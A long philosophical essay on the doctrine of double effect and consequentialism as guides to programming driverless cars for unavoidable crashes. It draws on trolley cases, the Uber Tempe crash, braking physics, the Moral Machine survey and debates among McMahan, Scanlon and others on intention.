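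The difference shows up in a case from *The badness of non-intentional harming* (Pruss, 2025). Alice is driving a trolley towards one stranger. She diverts it to another track, which also has one stranger on it but would get her to her destination three minutes sooner. She does not intend anyone's death, and the number of deaths is the same either way. A consequentialist who counted only deaths and minutes would have to approve, because diverting saves three minutes and adds no deaths. Pruss thinks Alice seems to have done something wrong. One explanation he considers is that she fails the proportionality condition, because saving three minutes is too little to justify killing someone, even when somebody else would otherwise die.

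Moschella argues that benefits and harms usually cannot be summed, because goods such as life, friendship and knowledge have no common unit. She instead uses the Golden Rule to test whether accepting a harm is fair. For example, a pilot in a just war who is considering bombing a tiny, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city should ask whether he would still do it if the people living nearby were his fellow citizens. If he would not, accepting their deaths is unfair to them, even though he does not intend those deaths.

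Moschella makes an exception for choices between larger and smaller amounts of the same good. If a trolley is heading for five people and could be turned towards one, and nobody knows anything about any of them, she thinks the only sensible choice is to turn it, because saving the five provides everything that saving the one would, and more. Knowing more can change the answer, for example if the one is the agent's eight-year-old daughter. A driverless car usually has very little information about the people in front of it, so her exception would be the normal case for its programmers.

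The exception is hard to defend on her own terms. The one person who dies is not among the five who live, and their death is just as great a loss when nobody knows their name. It is not obvious why strangers' lives can be added up if the lives of people we know cannot.

Practical wisdom also gives less predictable answers than a formula. Mangan, who thinks the principle of double effect perfectly valid, admits that moral theologians often reach opposite conclusions when they apply it to identical cases. This is a problem for a programmer, who needs one answer. A consequentialist programmer must also choose some weights by judgement, but anyone can then check the result.

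### Intention and character

Aquinas says that a person's intention determines the moral kind of an act, but he does not explain in the article on self-defence why intention matters so much. Moschella finds an explanation in new natural law theory. The theory starts from a list of basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship, that give everyone reasons to act. According to the theory, people act well when they pursue some of these goods while respecting the rest, in themselves and in others. Someone who chooses to destroy a life turns her will against a basic good, even if she does it for the sake of another basic good.

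According to Finnis, people also shape their character around what they choose. Someone who chooses a killing as a means has to treat it as something to achieve, and will have failed if the victim survives. Grisez says that such a person accepts being a killer as part of who she is, and that this lasts until she makes a contrary choice. Regret does not prevent it. Moschella gives the example of a spy who kills his girlfriend because she has discovered his identity, though he is sorry to do it. A person who accepts a death as a side effect can remain unwilling to take life.

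Moschella adds that nobody could obey an absolute rule against causing any harm to a basic good. For example, when she turns down dinner with friends to work on a paper, she does some damage to the friendship as a side effect. But people can always refrain from choosing to damage a basic good, so they can obey an absolute rule against that.

One objection is that accepting side effects also forms character. A driver who regularly endangered pedestrians to save a few minutes would become callous, whatever he intended. Moschella can agree, because she holds people responsible for the side effects they accept and would condemn the driver for unfairness. But then intending harm and accepting it as a side effect seem to differ only in degree in how they form character, and she needs more than that to support an absolute prohibition on only the first.

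Moschella compares critics who discuss double effect by itself to someone who meets Newton's second law without knowing any other physics. In her view, the principle belongs to an account of acting well that also includes fairness and keeping commitments, and nobody should expect it to work as a separate test. This context makes the principle easier to understand, but people who reject the rest of the account lose this reason for accepting it. Warren Quinn and other philosophers have tried to defend versions of the principle that do not depend on that account.

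### Applying the conditions to Swerve and Block

Suppose that a person makes the decision in both cases, either at the wheel or by writing the software in advance.

| Condition | Swerve | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the act | Steering off the road, which most defenders think is permissible in itself | Pushing an occupied car in front of a lorry, which is wrong |
| Intended effect | Missing the five | Saving the five |
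| Means | The turn saves the five, and hitting the one contributes nothing | The crash that crushes the occupant is what saves the five |
| Proportionate reason | Five lives against one | Five lives against one, but this cannot make up for using a bad means |
| Reducing the harm | Brake, sound the horn and leave the one as much room as possible | Look for another way to stop the lorry |

Most defenders of double effect conclude that the driver may swerve but the rescuer may not push. Block fails the third condition, and on the traditional absolute version of the principle it would fail even if the lorry were heading for five hundred people.

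Moschella would reach the same verdict on Block for a different reason. She does not think pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley is intentional killing, because the plan is to obstruct the trolley with his body and does not require his death. She says pushing him is wrong because it is unfair to force him, and that he could heroically jump himself. The same reasoning should apply to the occupant of the other car. If the occupant radioed the rescuer and asked him to use her car, Moschella's objection would seem to no longer apply. A defender of double effect who thinks pushing is intentional killing would still forbid using the car, because in the natural law tradition the victim's consent does not make intentional killing permissible.

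In Swerve, the fourth condition is harder to apply when deaths are only probable. Suppose again that the one person beside the road has a 0.9 chance of dying if the driver swerves, and that each of the five has a 0.19 chance if he does not. Staying on course would cause 0.95 expected deaths, so an act consequentialist would swerve to reduce expected deaths by 0.05. A defender of double effect could say that this is too weak a reason to drive into someone who would very likely die. Over a thousand such crashes, staying on course would kill about 50 more people than swerving, and she would have to accept that. If each of the five were certain to die, most defenders would think the reason strong enough.

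Some defenders would not let the driver swerve at all. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's list of acts that the Hebrew-Christian tradition forbids whatever the consequences, which includes "choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good". The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1982 paper by Anscombe when it describes absolutists who deny that double effect permits turning the trolley. One argument for their position is that a driver who sees someone beside the road and steers at her is choosing to kill, even if he wishes the verge were empty, because he chooses to drive a car into a person.

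The usual reply is that the driver chooses to steer onto the verge, and that the presence of the person there is only a circumstance, because his plan would work just as well without her. The absolutist also has to explain why the driver may stay on course, since he can see the five people in front of him too. The absolutist could say that he is trying to stop the car and has not chosen to drive at anyone. But this answer relies on his not having turned the wheel, and on Thomson's view he still kills the five.

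### Proportionalism

In 1965 the German Jesuit Peter Knauer proposed making the fourth condition the centre of the principle. He regarded death, pain and injury as evils but not yet moral wrongs, and argued that someone who causes them for a proportionate reason does not intend them in the morally important sense. Other Catholic theologians developed his proposal into a theory called proportionalism. They held that nobody could condemn an act such as killing without considering the agent's reasons, the circumstances and all the foreseeable consequences.

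Proportionalists can easily resolve some cases that caused trouble for Gury. In their view, a surgeon who amputates a leg causes a serious evil for a good enough reason, so they don't have to settle whether she intends the loss of the leg. They can also allow someone to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

Critics thought that proportionalists had abandoned the principle of double effect while still using its name. If a proportionate reason determines whether an agent intends a harm in the morally important sense, the first three conditions no longer exclude anything that the fourth would allow. Five lives could then justify pushing the car in Block. Proportionalists could still forbid it, but only because of its other bad consequences, as a rule consequentialist could. Di Nucci's objection to Pakaluk is very similar. Pope John Paul II rejected proportionalism in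 his 1993 encyclical *Veritatis Splendor*, insisting that some acts are always wrong because of their object.

Finnis objected to the weighing itself. He agreed that people can compare some evils, and that killing, for example, is worse than wounding. But in the passage Moschella quotes, he calls proportionalism irrational because it requires people to compare options that each offer some good the other lacks, and those goods have no common measure. This objection is less convincing than the first, because most of his own side also compare five deaths with one when they allow the driver to swerve.

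## The case that forced-choice dilemmas mislead, and the replies

Consequentialists and defenders of double effect disagree about Block, but both accept Block and Swerve as fair questions. Some critics reject such questions, objecting that real driving is nothing like the dilemmas, that engineers misuse them, that nobody has the right to choose the victims, or that the dilemmas leave out what a good agent does before an emergency.

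### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, partly because it could not recognise a person and a bicycle separately. It also made no allowance for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had set emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was not paying attention, and the company's safety management was weak.

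Herzberg was the only person in the car's path, and it could have braked for her without endangering anyone else, so the crash involved no choice between victims. We can see what went wrong without taking a view about Swerve. A consequentialist can say that better precautions would have been a small burden compared with the loss of a life, and a follower of Aquinas can say that Uber failed to take due care.

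*Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes two earlier crashes, both in 2016. One of Google's experimental cars collided with a bus, and a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a white truck that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the person in the car. These crashes did not involve a choice between victims either. Three crashes with early technology cannot show that such a choice will never arise, but if the engineers had spent all their time on Swerve, they would not have prevented any of them.

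### Certainty and blame

Nyholm and his collaborator Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that crashes differ from trolley cases in two important ways, and Noah Goodall published a similar critique that year. First, people who discuss a trolley case know exactly what each option will do, while a car's designers have only estimates. Second, people who discuss trolley cases set responsibility aside. If a student asks whether someone who pushed a man off a bridge would go to jail, the teacher usually tells her to ignore that and say what would be right. After a real crash, people do ask who is responsible. Google accepted part of the responsibility for hitting the bus, Tesla denied any, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a settlement.

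Responsibility may also affect who should face the danger. Suppose the five people in Swerve ran onto the crossing against a red light for a bet, while the one person was waiting for a bus. Antti Kauppinen argues that when one party's recklessness causes an emergency, it can be fitting for that party to bear more of the risk. Kamm similarly points out that in the trolley cases she discusses, nobody is more to blame than anyone else for being in danger, and she thinks people who write about real crashes cannot assume this.

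An act consequentialist who counts only deaths will treat the five the same whether they were reckless or careful, so for her the original case left out nothing relevant. A defender of double effect might treat them differently, because their recklessness could affect whether saving them is a proportionate reason for killing the one. A programmer who copied the defender's verdict on the original case would miss a factor that double effect can take into account.

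These details are easy to add, however. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a thought experiment can include a switch with only an 80 per cent chance of turning the trolley, or a rule about who will be liable. The versions of Swerve with probabilities already include uncertain outcomes. The objection counts against very simple dilemmas, but not against imagined cases in general.

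The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and would rather discuss mundane ones, such as how a car should behave at a pedestrian crossing. He thinks the mundane ones raise the really hard questions, because a whole city has to agree on the answers. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview published by Justice Everywhere, he says it is a mistake to treat unavoidable crashes as trolley problems. He also doubts that a car in a trolley case would have enough control to decide anything. A slow-moving car can probably stop, and a car moving too fast to stop probably cannot choose precisely what to hit.

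Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, adapts a plausible exception from Goodall. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. Such events may be very rare, but that is a weak reason to ignore them. If millions of cars drive for decades, some will face a case like this, and their software will determine what they do.

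### Braking in a straight line

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that the dilemma disappears once people consider how tyres work. If a properly serviced car is about to hit something and no other vehicle is involved, it should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, whoever is in front of it.

Tyres grip a road better when they are rolling than when they are sliding. Braking and turning both use this grip, and if together they demand more than the tyres can supply, the car skids. In a common simplified model, the limit is:

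(braking force)² + (turning force)² ≤ (maximum grip)²

A car that uses 60 per cent of its grip to turn therefore has at most 80 per cent left for braking. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 kilometres an hour when someone steps out 20 metres ahead, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. If it brakes at once in a straight line, it will hit that person at about 32 kilometres an hour. If it uses 60 per cent of its grip to swerve, it will move nearly four metres sideways in those 20 metres, which should be enough to miss her, but it will still be doing about 43 kilometres an hour when it reaches anyone standing beside the road.

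That difference in speed greatly affects a pedestrian's chance of survival. A study Davnall quotes found that the risk of death at 50 kilometres an hour is more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. If the car turns too sharply and skids, it may also spin and hit something side-on. Davnall quotes a driver's risk of dying in a 30-mile-an-hour impact as 3 per cent for a frontal impact and 25 per cent for one on the driver's side.

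The car's sensors also provide very little information about what it would be swerving into. They may detect two people on the pavement but miss a third behind them, or miss a ditch hidden by a grass verge. If a group of schoolchildren has run into the road, some of them may jump back onto the pavement just as the car turns towards it.

These are good reasons to make straight-line braking the default, but the physics does not show that swerving is always worse. On the figures above, a person hit at 43 kilometres an hour probably faces two or three times the risk of a person hit at 32, so the total risk would still be greater if five people were hit at the lower speed. Davnall admits it is tempting to think that saving enough people would justify a swerve, but replies that the car could rarely count them reliably or predict whether it would stay in control. That reply depends on the quality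 of the sensors, which may improve.

Where the argument works, consequentialists and defenders of double effect should both tell the car to brake. Braking has the least expected harm, and there is no proportionate reason to endanger a bystander with a manoeuvre expected to do more. The argument does not apply to Swerve, where the brakes have failed. Davnall sets such cases aside because modern brakes seldom fail without warning. It does not apply to Block either, because Block involves several vehicles, and Davnall offers only a tentative case for braking in those situations. When a heavy truck is coming straight at a car, even stopping completely does little to soften the collision.

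### Cases that may never happen

Keeling has a reply that would work even if no driverless car ever faced a trolley case. He compares these cases to the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law predicts quite accurately how many real gases behave. In physics, then, an imaginary case can teach us about real ones. Someone who says that trolley cases are irrelevant because they will not happen is assuming that only real cases can do this.

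In the same way, Keeling thinks, an idealised case can show which features of an act make it right or wrong. He uses one to challenge Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. If harm were all that mattered, a surgeon would have to kill one patient to save five with his organs. Since most people think that would be wrong, something besides harm must matter. This is a fair argument against anyone who thinks only harm matters, but De Freitas and his colleagues said only that avoiding it was the main safety goal.

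Keeling also describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let him hit and kill them, or it can accelerate into him, which will kill him but deflect the skid. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. He concludes that it matters whether a car does harm or only allows it.

When a moral demand is excessive, it is usually because of the burden on the person who has to meet it, such as lost money, danger or a lifetime of guilt. An empty car would bear none of these burdens. Someone could still say that killing the motorcyclist would wrong him, but a consequentialist will deny it, and the example gives her no new reason to change her mind. The example does not directly support double effect either, since it contrasts doing harm with allowing it.

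The comparison with physics has limits too. Physicists can measure a real gas and find out where the ideal gas law fails, for example at very high pressure. Moral philosophers can't take such measurements, so it is harder for them to know when a principle that works in a simple case will fail in a complicated one. Keeling says that a property such as letting someone die is either morally relevant or not, regardless of what other relevant properties are present. But a property can matter more in one setting than in another. The number of people saved seems to settle what Foot's tram driver should do, but it does not settle what the surgeon should do.

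The intuitions used as data may also be unreliable. Keeling expects that when people judge two cases differently, the cases differ in some morally important way. Yet after more than fifty years philosophers have not agreed on a principle that fits all the usual verdicts, and some of the verdicts look arbitrary. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people object to pushing the heavy man off the footbridge but accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. His fall is the means of stopping the trolley in both cases, so double effect cannot explain the difference. If people's reactions to trolley cases depend on details like this, their reactions to Swerve and Block, which closely resemble trolley cases, are not very trustworthy either.

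Someone who accepts this can still reason about driverless cars from more general judgements, for instance that killing more people is worse than killing fewer, or that people should not be in extra danger from cars they did not choose to ride in. But she will give little weight to how she feels about a particular crash. This weakens defences of double effect that rely mainly on the contrast between turning the trolley and pushing the man. It affects Moschella's defence less, because she derives the principle from an account of basic goods. Consequentialists can no longer draw much support from the popular verdict on Bystander at the Switch, but they also have less reason to worry about the one on Fat Man.

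### Values first, risks later

Keeling thinks the objection about certainty fails for a more technical reason. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, an agent should choose the action a with the highest value of:

Σ cr(ω) × u(a, ω)

Here ω is a way the world might be, cr(ω) is the agent's confidence that the world is that way, and u(a, ω) is how good or bad it would be to do a in that world. If a pedestrian may or may not step into the road, there are two such worlds to consider. Keeling argues that trolley cases help us decide what is valuable, which we must do before we can bring in the probabilities and calculate expected value.

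This formula is broader than the one for expected harm, because u can depend on how a death came about as well as on the fact that someone died. A programmer could count a death that the car allows as 1 and an intended killing as 10. In Block, the car would then not push the other vehicle, because five allowed deaths count for less than one intended killing. But it would push if the lorry were heading for eleven people, so this is not the absolute prohibition that many Catholic writers defend. An infinite weight on intended killing would make the prohibition absolute, but it would have absurd results in other cases. The car could not push a vehicle whose load was almost certainly sandbags, because any chance that the load was a person would outweigh all the lives the push could save.

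Davnall denies that people can settle values first and risks later, and borrows an example from Barbara Fried. A city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Construction carries a very small risk that somebody will die, and not building disappoints a great many fans. The planners need to decide whether to build and how much to spend on safety. If they start by asking what would be right if they knew the outcome, they have to ask whether sport is worth a worker's life, which is a different question.

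A consequentialist can defend Keeling's two steps here if she is willing to say that enough enjoyment could outweigh one certain death, which most people are unwilling to say. A defender of double effect would count the workers' deaths as side effects. The Salmanticenses held that the more certain a bad effect is, the stronger the reason for accepting it must be. On that view, the likelihood of a death affects whether the act is permissible, so a verdict about certain deaths is a poor guide to a decision about small risks.

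### Dilemmas as tests for software

Some computer scientists have used dilemmas, which philosophers use to compare explanations, to grade machines. LaCroix thinks grading machines this way is a category mistake. A machine-learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a way of scoring a system's performance on it. The data can come from a survey such as the Moral Machine, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare. In 2017 three members of the Moral Machine team and other colleagues proposed a system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes.

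A car that scored well on such a benchmark would be good at matching the survey's average answer. LaCroix objects that this answer is a fact about the people surveyed, but researchers present matching it as a measure of how ethical the car is. He worries that companies will do the same to sell cars. Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that this would justify the survey for someone with that view, but says many researchers do not seem to realise that they are substituting public opinion for ethics.

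LaCroix argues that philosophers who compare trolley cases can conclude only that if people have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. He also says that moral dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. That does not fit Foot's paper well, since her puzzle about the tram driver and the judge arose only because people were sure of the answer in both cases. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate software if philosophers had established that utilitarianism was correct, so his real objection is that philosophers have not agreed on the answers. That is a good objection to treating survey responses as the correct answers.

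A consequentialist can test a car by checking whether it takes the option with the least expected harm. A defender of double effect cannot test a car so easily, because two cars might make the same movement for different reasons.

Even people who agree about a dilemma can draw the wrong lesson from it. Basl and Behrends stress that programmers of modern driverless cars rely heavily on machine learning instead of writing out every movement. The programmers supply examples of desirable behaviour, and the system generalises from them. Two programmers might therefore disagree about how many of the examples should involve unavoidable crashes. One says that it is vital for the car to do the right thing in a crash, while the other says that so much crash training will make it worse at ordinary driving and cause more crashes.

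Suppose that crash training would save five people a year in unavoidable crashes, but that twenty more would die because the cars drove worse at other times. Designers who want to save the most lives should leave the training out, even if their cars sometimes hit five people when they could have hit one. Basl and Behrends do not claim that the real figures would look like this. They argue that a trolley case teaches a principle, which designers have to apply to everything the car will do. This is a problem for a consequentialist who wants every crash to have the lowest expected harm, but not for one who compares whole policies. A defender of double effect could also accept leaving the training out, since the designers would foresee the extra crash deaths without intending them.

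Basl and Behrends also show how easily a trolley case can change when it is adapted to driverless cars. As a parallel to pushing the man off the footbridge, they suggest an empty, out-of-control car that will hit five people unless a second driverless car, with one passenger, drives into it. But the second car would stop the first just as well without its passenger, so by Thomson's vanishing test the passenger's death is a side effect, whereas the man on the footbridge is the means. According to Nyholm, Kamm similarly thinks that philosophers built the trolley cases very carefully to bring out particular distinctions, and that many of the supposed driverless-car versions no longer do so.

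Keeling concedes to critics of dilemmas that no real car could follow an algorithm that takes a trolley case as input and gives the car's action as output. Some philosophers have proposed such algorithms. Derek Leben's, for example, compares the lowest chance of survival that anyone has under each option, and chooses the option where it is highest. In the version of Swerve where each of the five has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if the car stays, and the one has a 10 per cent chance if it swerves, Leben's car would stay. A real car would not have information on how many people were involved or how likely each was to survive, and engineers do not generally build cars around explicit rules of this kind.

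Keeling defends a more modest use of trolley cases. Utilitarians often distinguish what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. They may think that an act is right because it produces the most happiness, but that people produce more happiness by acting from gratitude and kindness than by calculating. Similarly, Keeling says, trolley cases can help explain what matters in a crash, and engineers, philosophers and others can use that explanation when they design a car. This suits consequentialists well, since they can judge any design by its results. It is less clear that it suits defenders of double effect, who hold that the reasoning behind an act is part of what makes it right or wrong.

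### The right to choose victims

"The Moral Machine experiment" makes a moral argument for its survey. Driverless cars might save many lives, but only if people are willing to use them, and people may refuse if the cars crash in ways they find unacceptable. The paper concludes that anyone who designs ethical rules for machines must at least know what the public thinks.

John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, replied to them in 2020. In Nyholm's summary, Harris thinks a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons. He also objects to the idea that a car should "target" anyone. He thinks machines should not be in a position to judge who lives, or to punish people by condemning them to death.

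His first point still leaves a role for the survey, since legislators can deliberate slowly and still want to know what the public thinks. The second is more serious. If it means that nobody should decide in advance who dies, that is impossible. A rule that the car must always brake in its lane also determines who dies in Swerve, and whoever adopts the rule can work that out. But adopting such a rule differs from programming a car to assess the people in front of it and choose who dies. The Moral Machine's dilemmas included criminals, executives and athletes. Davnall points out that a car could recognise them only by constantly collecting personal data about everybody on the street, and that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wanted to rule out discrimination on such grounds.

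This objection is hardest on consequentialists because they must compare the possible victims whenever a difference between them affects the expected harm. That is how the rider with the helmet became a target. In Swerve, a defender of double effect can say that the car aims at nobody and only steers away from the five. But she still has to explain to the one person's family why the designers chose that rule, and the distinction may not comfort them much.

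Himmelreich's version of the objection is political. People disagree deeply about which moral principles are true, so a solution based on one set of principles is unlikely to win broad acceptance. He thinks society needs a compromise between people's values, whereas trolley cases are about what one individual should do. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, because a majority might want cars to follow an immoral rule. He also argues that nearly everyone accepts laws against theft and murder, even though the arguments for those laws are partly moral.

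Legislators cannot wait for philosophers to agree. If the law does not specify what a car may do when a crash is unavoidable, manufacturers will decide, and the public may find out only after somebody has died. This is a reason to debate rare crashes openly and in advance, and imagined cases are a convenient way to do that. Kamm invented one for a similar purpose in 1996. In it, someone had to program a self-driving ambulance either always or never to put speed first when carrying dying patients, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians. She has since said that the case differs in important ways from the real ethics of driverless cars, but it does concern a policy instead of a sudden decision.

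### What happens before the emergency

Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison reacted to a dilemma in which one lifeboat can reach either five people or one. She refused to answer and said the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood agrees and says the same about many trolley cases. He thinks it is indeterminate what the agent should do, and that the real moral issue is how anyone let the situation arise.

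An Aristotelian has further objections to forced-choice dilemmas. Practical wisdom includes noticing that a situation is becoming dangerous, so a good driver slows down near a school before any child steps out. Suppose two drivers face Swerve. One had her brakes serviced last week, and the other has ignored a warning light for a month. They have the same two options and may make the same choice, but most people would judge them very differently.

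Dario Cecchini and Veljko Dubljević study judgements about traffic with their agent, deed and consequences model, which can represent this difference. In the model, a moral judgement combines assessments of a person's character and intentions, what she does, and what results. The two drivers differ only in their character and intentions. A forced-choice dilemma usually specifies the deeds and the consequences but includes almost no information about the agent.

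Nassim JafariNaimi claims that comparing real crashes to trolley cases reduces ethics to numbers and imposes a utilitarian way of thinking. This criticism has some force against the Moral Machine, but Nyholm notes that Foot and Thomson used their cases to argue that numbers are not all that matters. The format does impose a fixed list of options, which affects both theories. A consequentialist who compares only two options will miss a third that hurts nobody. Many defenders of double effect think that agents must reduce the harm they foresee, but someone who has accepted that there are only two options has stopped looking for ways to do so. In Swerve, a careful driver would try the handbrake, change down a gear and scrape along a barrier if there was one.

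Wood's answer helps people who can prevent a dilemma more than people who are already in one. A shipowner who hears about the single lifeboat should buy more, but the sailor rowing it tonight cannot, and learning that the owner was negligent does not help him. A company that makes driverless cars is in both positions, because it can fit a second set of brakes and must also write the software that will run if both sets fail.

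## Does intending a harm make it harder to justify than foreseeing it?

Whoever writes that software has to decide whether the car may push someone in Block as well as swerve in Swerve. Consequentialists and defenders of double effect answer differently because they disagree about intention. Philosophers usually argue about intention using two cases from war.

A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Both fight for a just cause, and both raids would end the war equally soon. Most people think the tactical bomber may go ahead if the factory is important enough, but the terror bomber may not.

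*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) discusses a version in which the two raids are physically identical. Each pilot bombs a military facility and also destroys the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber aims at the facility only because hitting it will cause an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants the children's deaths to frighten their government into surrendering. Anyone who still thinks only the terror bomber acts wrongly must think his intention makes the difference.

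The absolute version of double effect forbids terror bombing however many lives it would save. Under the weaker, comparative version, a general might have to save, for example, 200 people to justify 100 foreseen deaths but 2,000 to justify 100 intended ones.

### The dead are equally dead

A consequentialist will point out that both raids kill the same children and end the same war. The children's parents would get little comfort from hearing that the pilot was aiming at the building next door. If only outcomes matter, the raids are either both right or both wrong.

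Consequentialists can still explain why people recoil from the terror bomber. A pilot who is willing to kill children as a means may do it again when it is less useful, and an army that allows such raids will probably carry out too many of them. McMahan adds that some consequentialists could hold that a bad intention in itself makes the world slightly worse. But on that view, saving one more life would presumably outweigh the bad intention.

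This objection assumes that only outcomes matter, which defenders of double effect deny, so it does not refute their view. But they need to explain what else matters. Thomas Nagel suggested that someone who aims at evil, even as a means, is guided by evil. For example, if the children moved to another building, the terror bomber would have to go after them. Jonathan Bennett replied that Nagel's argument is persuasive only when someone wants the evil for its own sake. He added that the tactical bomber also keeps following a path he knows will lead to the children's deaths.

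Moschella takes Nagel's side. She argues that a means is itself a goal while someone is pursuing it, so the terror bomber has to plan his raid to kill people. The tactical bomber will choose a time when fewer people are nearby, or a more accurate bomb if he has one. The two pilots would therefore act differently if circumstances changed, but this doesn't explain why the difference should matter when circumstances stay the same and both raids kill the same children. Nagel thought there was no decisive answer to that question.

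Moschella's own answer relies mainly on her theory of basic goods, but she also argues that the strictest moral rules should cover what people choose, because people control their choices completely and the effects of those choices only partly. The second argument is weak here, since the tactical bomber has just as much control over whether he drops his bombs as the terror bomber does.

### Looking inward

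Thomson objects that defenders of double effect give people strange advice. Suppose one of the pilots asks us beforehand whether he may bomb the facility, and we don't know which pilot he is. A defender would apparently have to reply that it depends on what he would intend. In a passage McMahan quotes, Thomson calls this "a queer performance". She thinks the pilot should consider the facts about the war, the facility and the hospital rather than examine his own intentions.

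T. M. Scanlon develops Thomson's objection in his half of *Intention and Permissibility*, a symposium with Dancy. He imagines a commander who describes a planned raid to the Prime Minister and asks whether it is morally permissible. It would be odd for the Prime Minister to ask which of the expected results the commander would be aiming at. Thomson makes the same point with the example of a doctor. A dying patient wants a painkiller that will also kill him, and his doctor, who dislikes him, would enjoy giving it. She has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

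Scanlon thinks intention seems relevant because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how someone decided. Suppose someone breaks a promise to make money. Afterwards, people may criticise him for putting money first. But his act was wrong because he had promised, and he should have been thinking about the promise when he decided.

He treats the bombers in the same way. In war, he says, people may use deadly force only for a military objective, and only if they take care to limit civilian casualties and those casualties are proportionate. Frightening a government by killing civilians is not a military objective in this sense, so a raid that does only that is unjustified. The terror bomber's intention shows that he misunderstands what justifies a raid, but it is not what makes the raid wrong.

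If this is right, bombing the facility beside the hospital is permissible for both pilots or for neither. The terror bomber is a worse person, but he is permitted to drop his bombs if destroying the facility is important enough.

Moschella objects that Scanlon assumes what he needs to prove. Scanlon has to explain, without mentioning intention, why destroying a factory can justify civilian deaths when frightening a government cannot. He begins to do this when he discusses a hospital that withholds medicine from a patient so that his organs can save five others. He thinks withholding it is wrong because each person has a special claim over his own body, so the usefulness of someone's organs does not justify an exception to the duty to treat him. The hospital would, however, be allowed to give the medicine to five other patients who needed it. A similar argument might cover terror bombing,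 where the civilians' deaths themselves are useful. Scanlon presents this explanation tentatively and admits that he has no full defence of it.

Scanlon's explanation would also rule out pushing in Block, because the rescue works only by using the occupant's body. A programmer could apply this explanation by checking what stops the lorry, without asking what anyone intends.

McMahan thinks Thomson has misdescribed the pilot's question. Someone who sincerely wants to know whether he may bomb has usually not decided on his intention yet. The terror bomber already has one, and he might want to know whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, in which case "No" is a sensible answer. This seems right, because a pilot can follow the rule "Do not kill children in order to frighten their government" by not adopting that plan, without examining his own mind.

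Scanlon replies that people cannot choose what to see as a reason, so it makes no sense to tell the terror bomber to drop the same bombs for a better reason. McMahan tests this with the case of a man who could save a stranger with trivial sacrifice but sees no reason to do it. If permissibility covers only what people can choose, and the man cannot choose to see the stranger's need as a reason, then he is not required to save her. McMahan thinks this conclusion is absurd, and that people can think about their reasons and decide which ones to act on.

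Thomson also imagines a man called Alfred, who wants his sick wife dead and plans to give her what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure. Thomson says he may surely give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her, but not with the intention of killing her. He adds that if the medicine were so expensive that nobody could require Alfred to give it up, the rest of us should encourage him to go ahead in the belief that he is committing murder.

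McMahan would also let a commander send a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children if the only other pilot would probably be shot down. So he and Scanlon disagree less than they first seem to. Both would let the raid happen and would think badly of the pilot, but they disagree about whether the pilot has done something impermissible.

Kamm also denies that the terror bomber's intention makes the raid impermissible. She argues that the bomber's victims cannot complain about his intention, because it changes nothing for them. McMahan replies with a case in which a murderer is about to kill a man. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. Then you realise that his organs could save several people and that the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man in the head yourself. He would have died at the same time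 anyway, but shooting him still seems wrong.

Kamm and Thomson both think that killing is often worse than letting die, even though the difference sometimes changes nothing for the victim. They therefore need a reason beyond the effect on the victim to dismiss the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm. A consequentialist does not, because she can reject both distinctions.

### Is the occupant's death intended?

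Even if intention matters, defenders of double effect have to say which harms an agent intends. Bennett argued that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. If they hid in deep shelters and came out after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. It seems to follow that he doesn't intend to kill anyone.

The same argument applies to Block, where the rescuer does not need the occupant to die. He seems to need the lorry to crush her, which is already a harm, but a strict critic could say that even this is a side effect, because he needs only her weight and 70 kilograms of luggage would have worked just as well. If she somehow climbed out unhurt, the five would still be safe and he would be delighted.

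If the critic is right, using the car meets the condition that a bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The rescuer could then defend the push by arguing that saving five lives is a proportionate reason for causing one death. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that hardly any plan strictly requires harming somebody. If agents intend only what their plans strictly require, double effect forbids very little.

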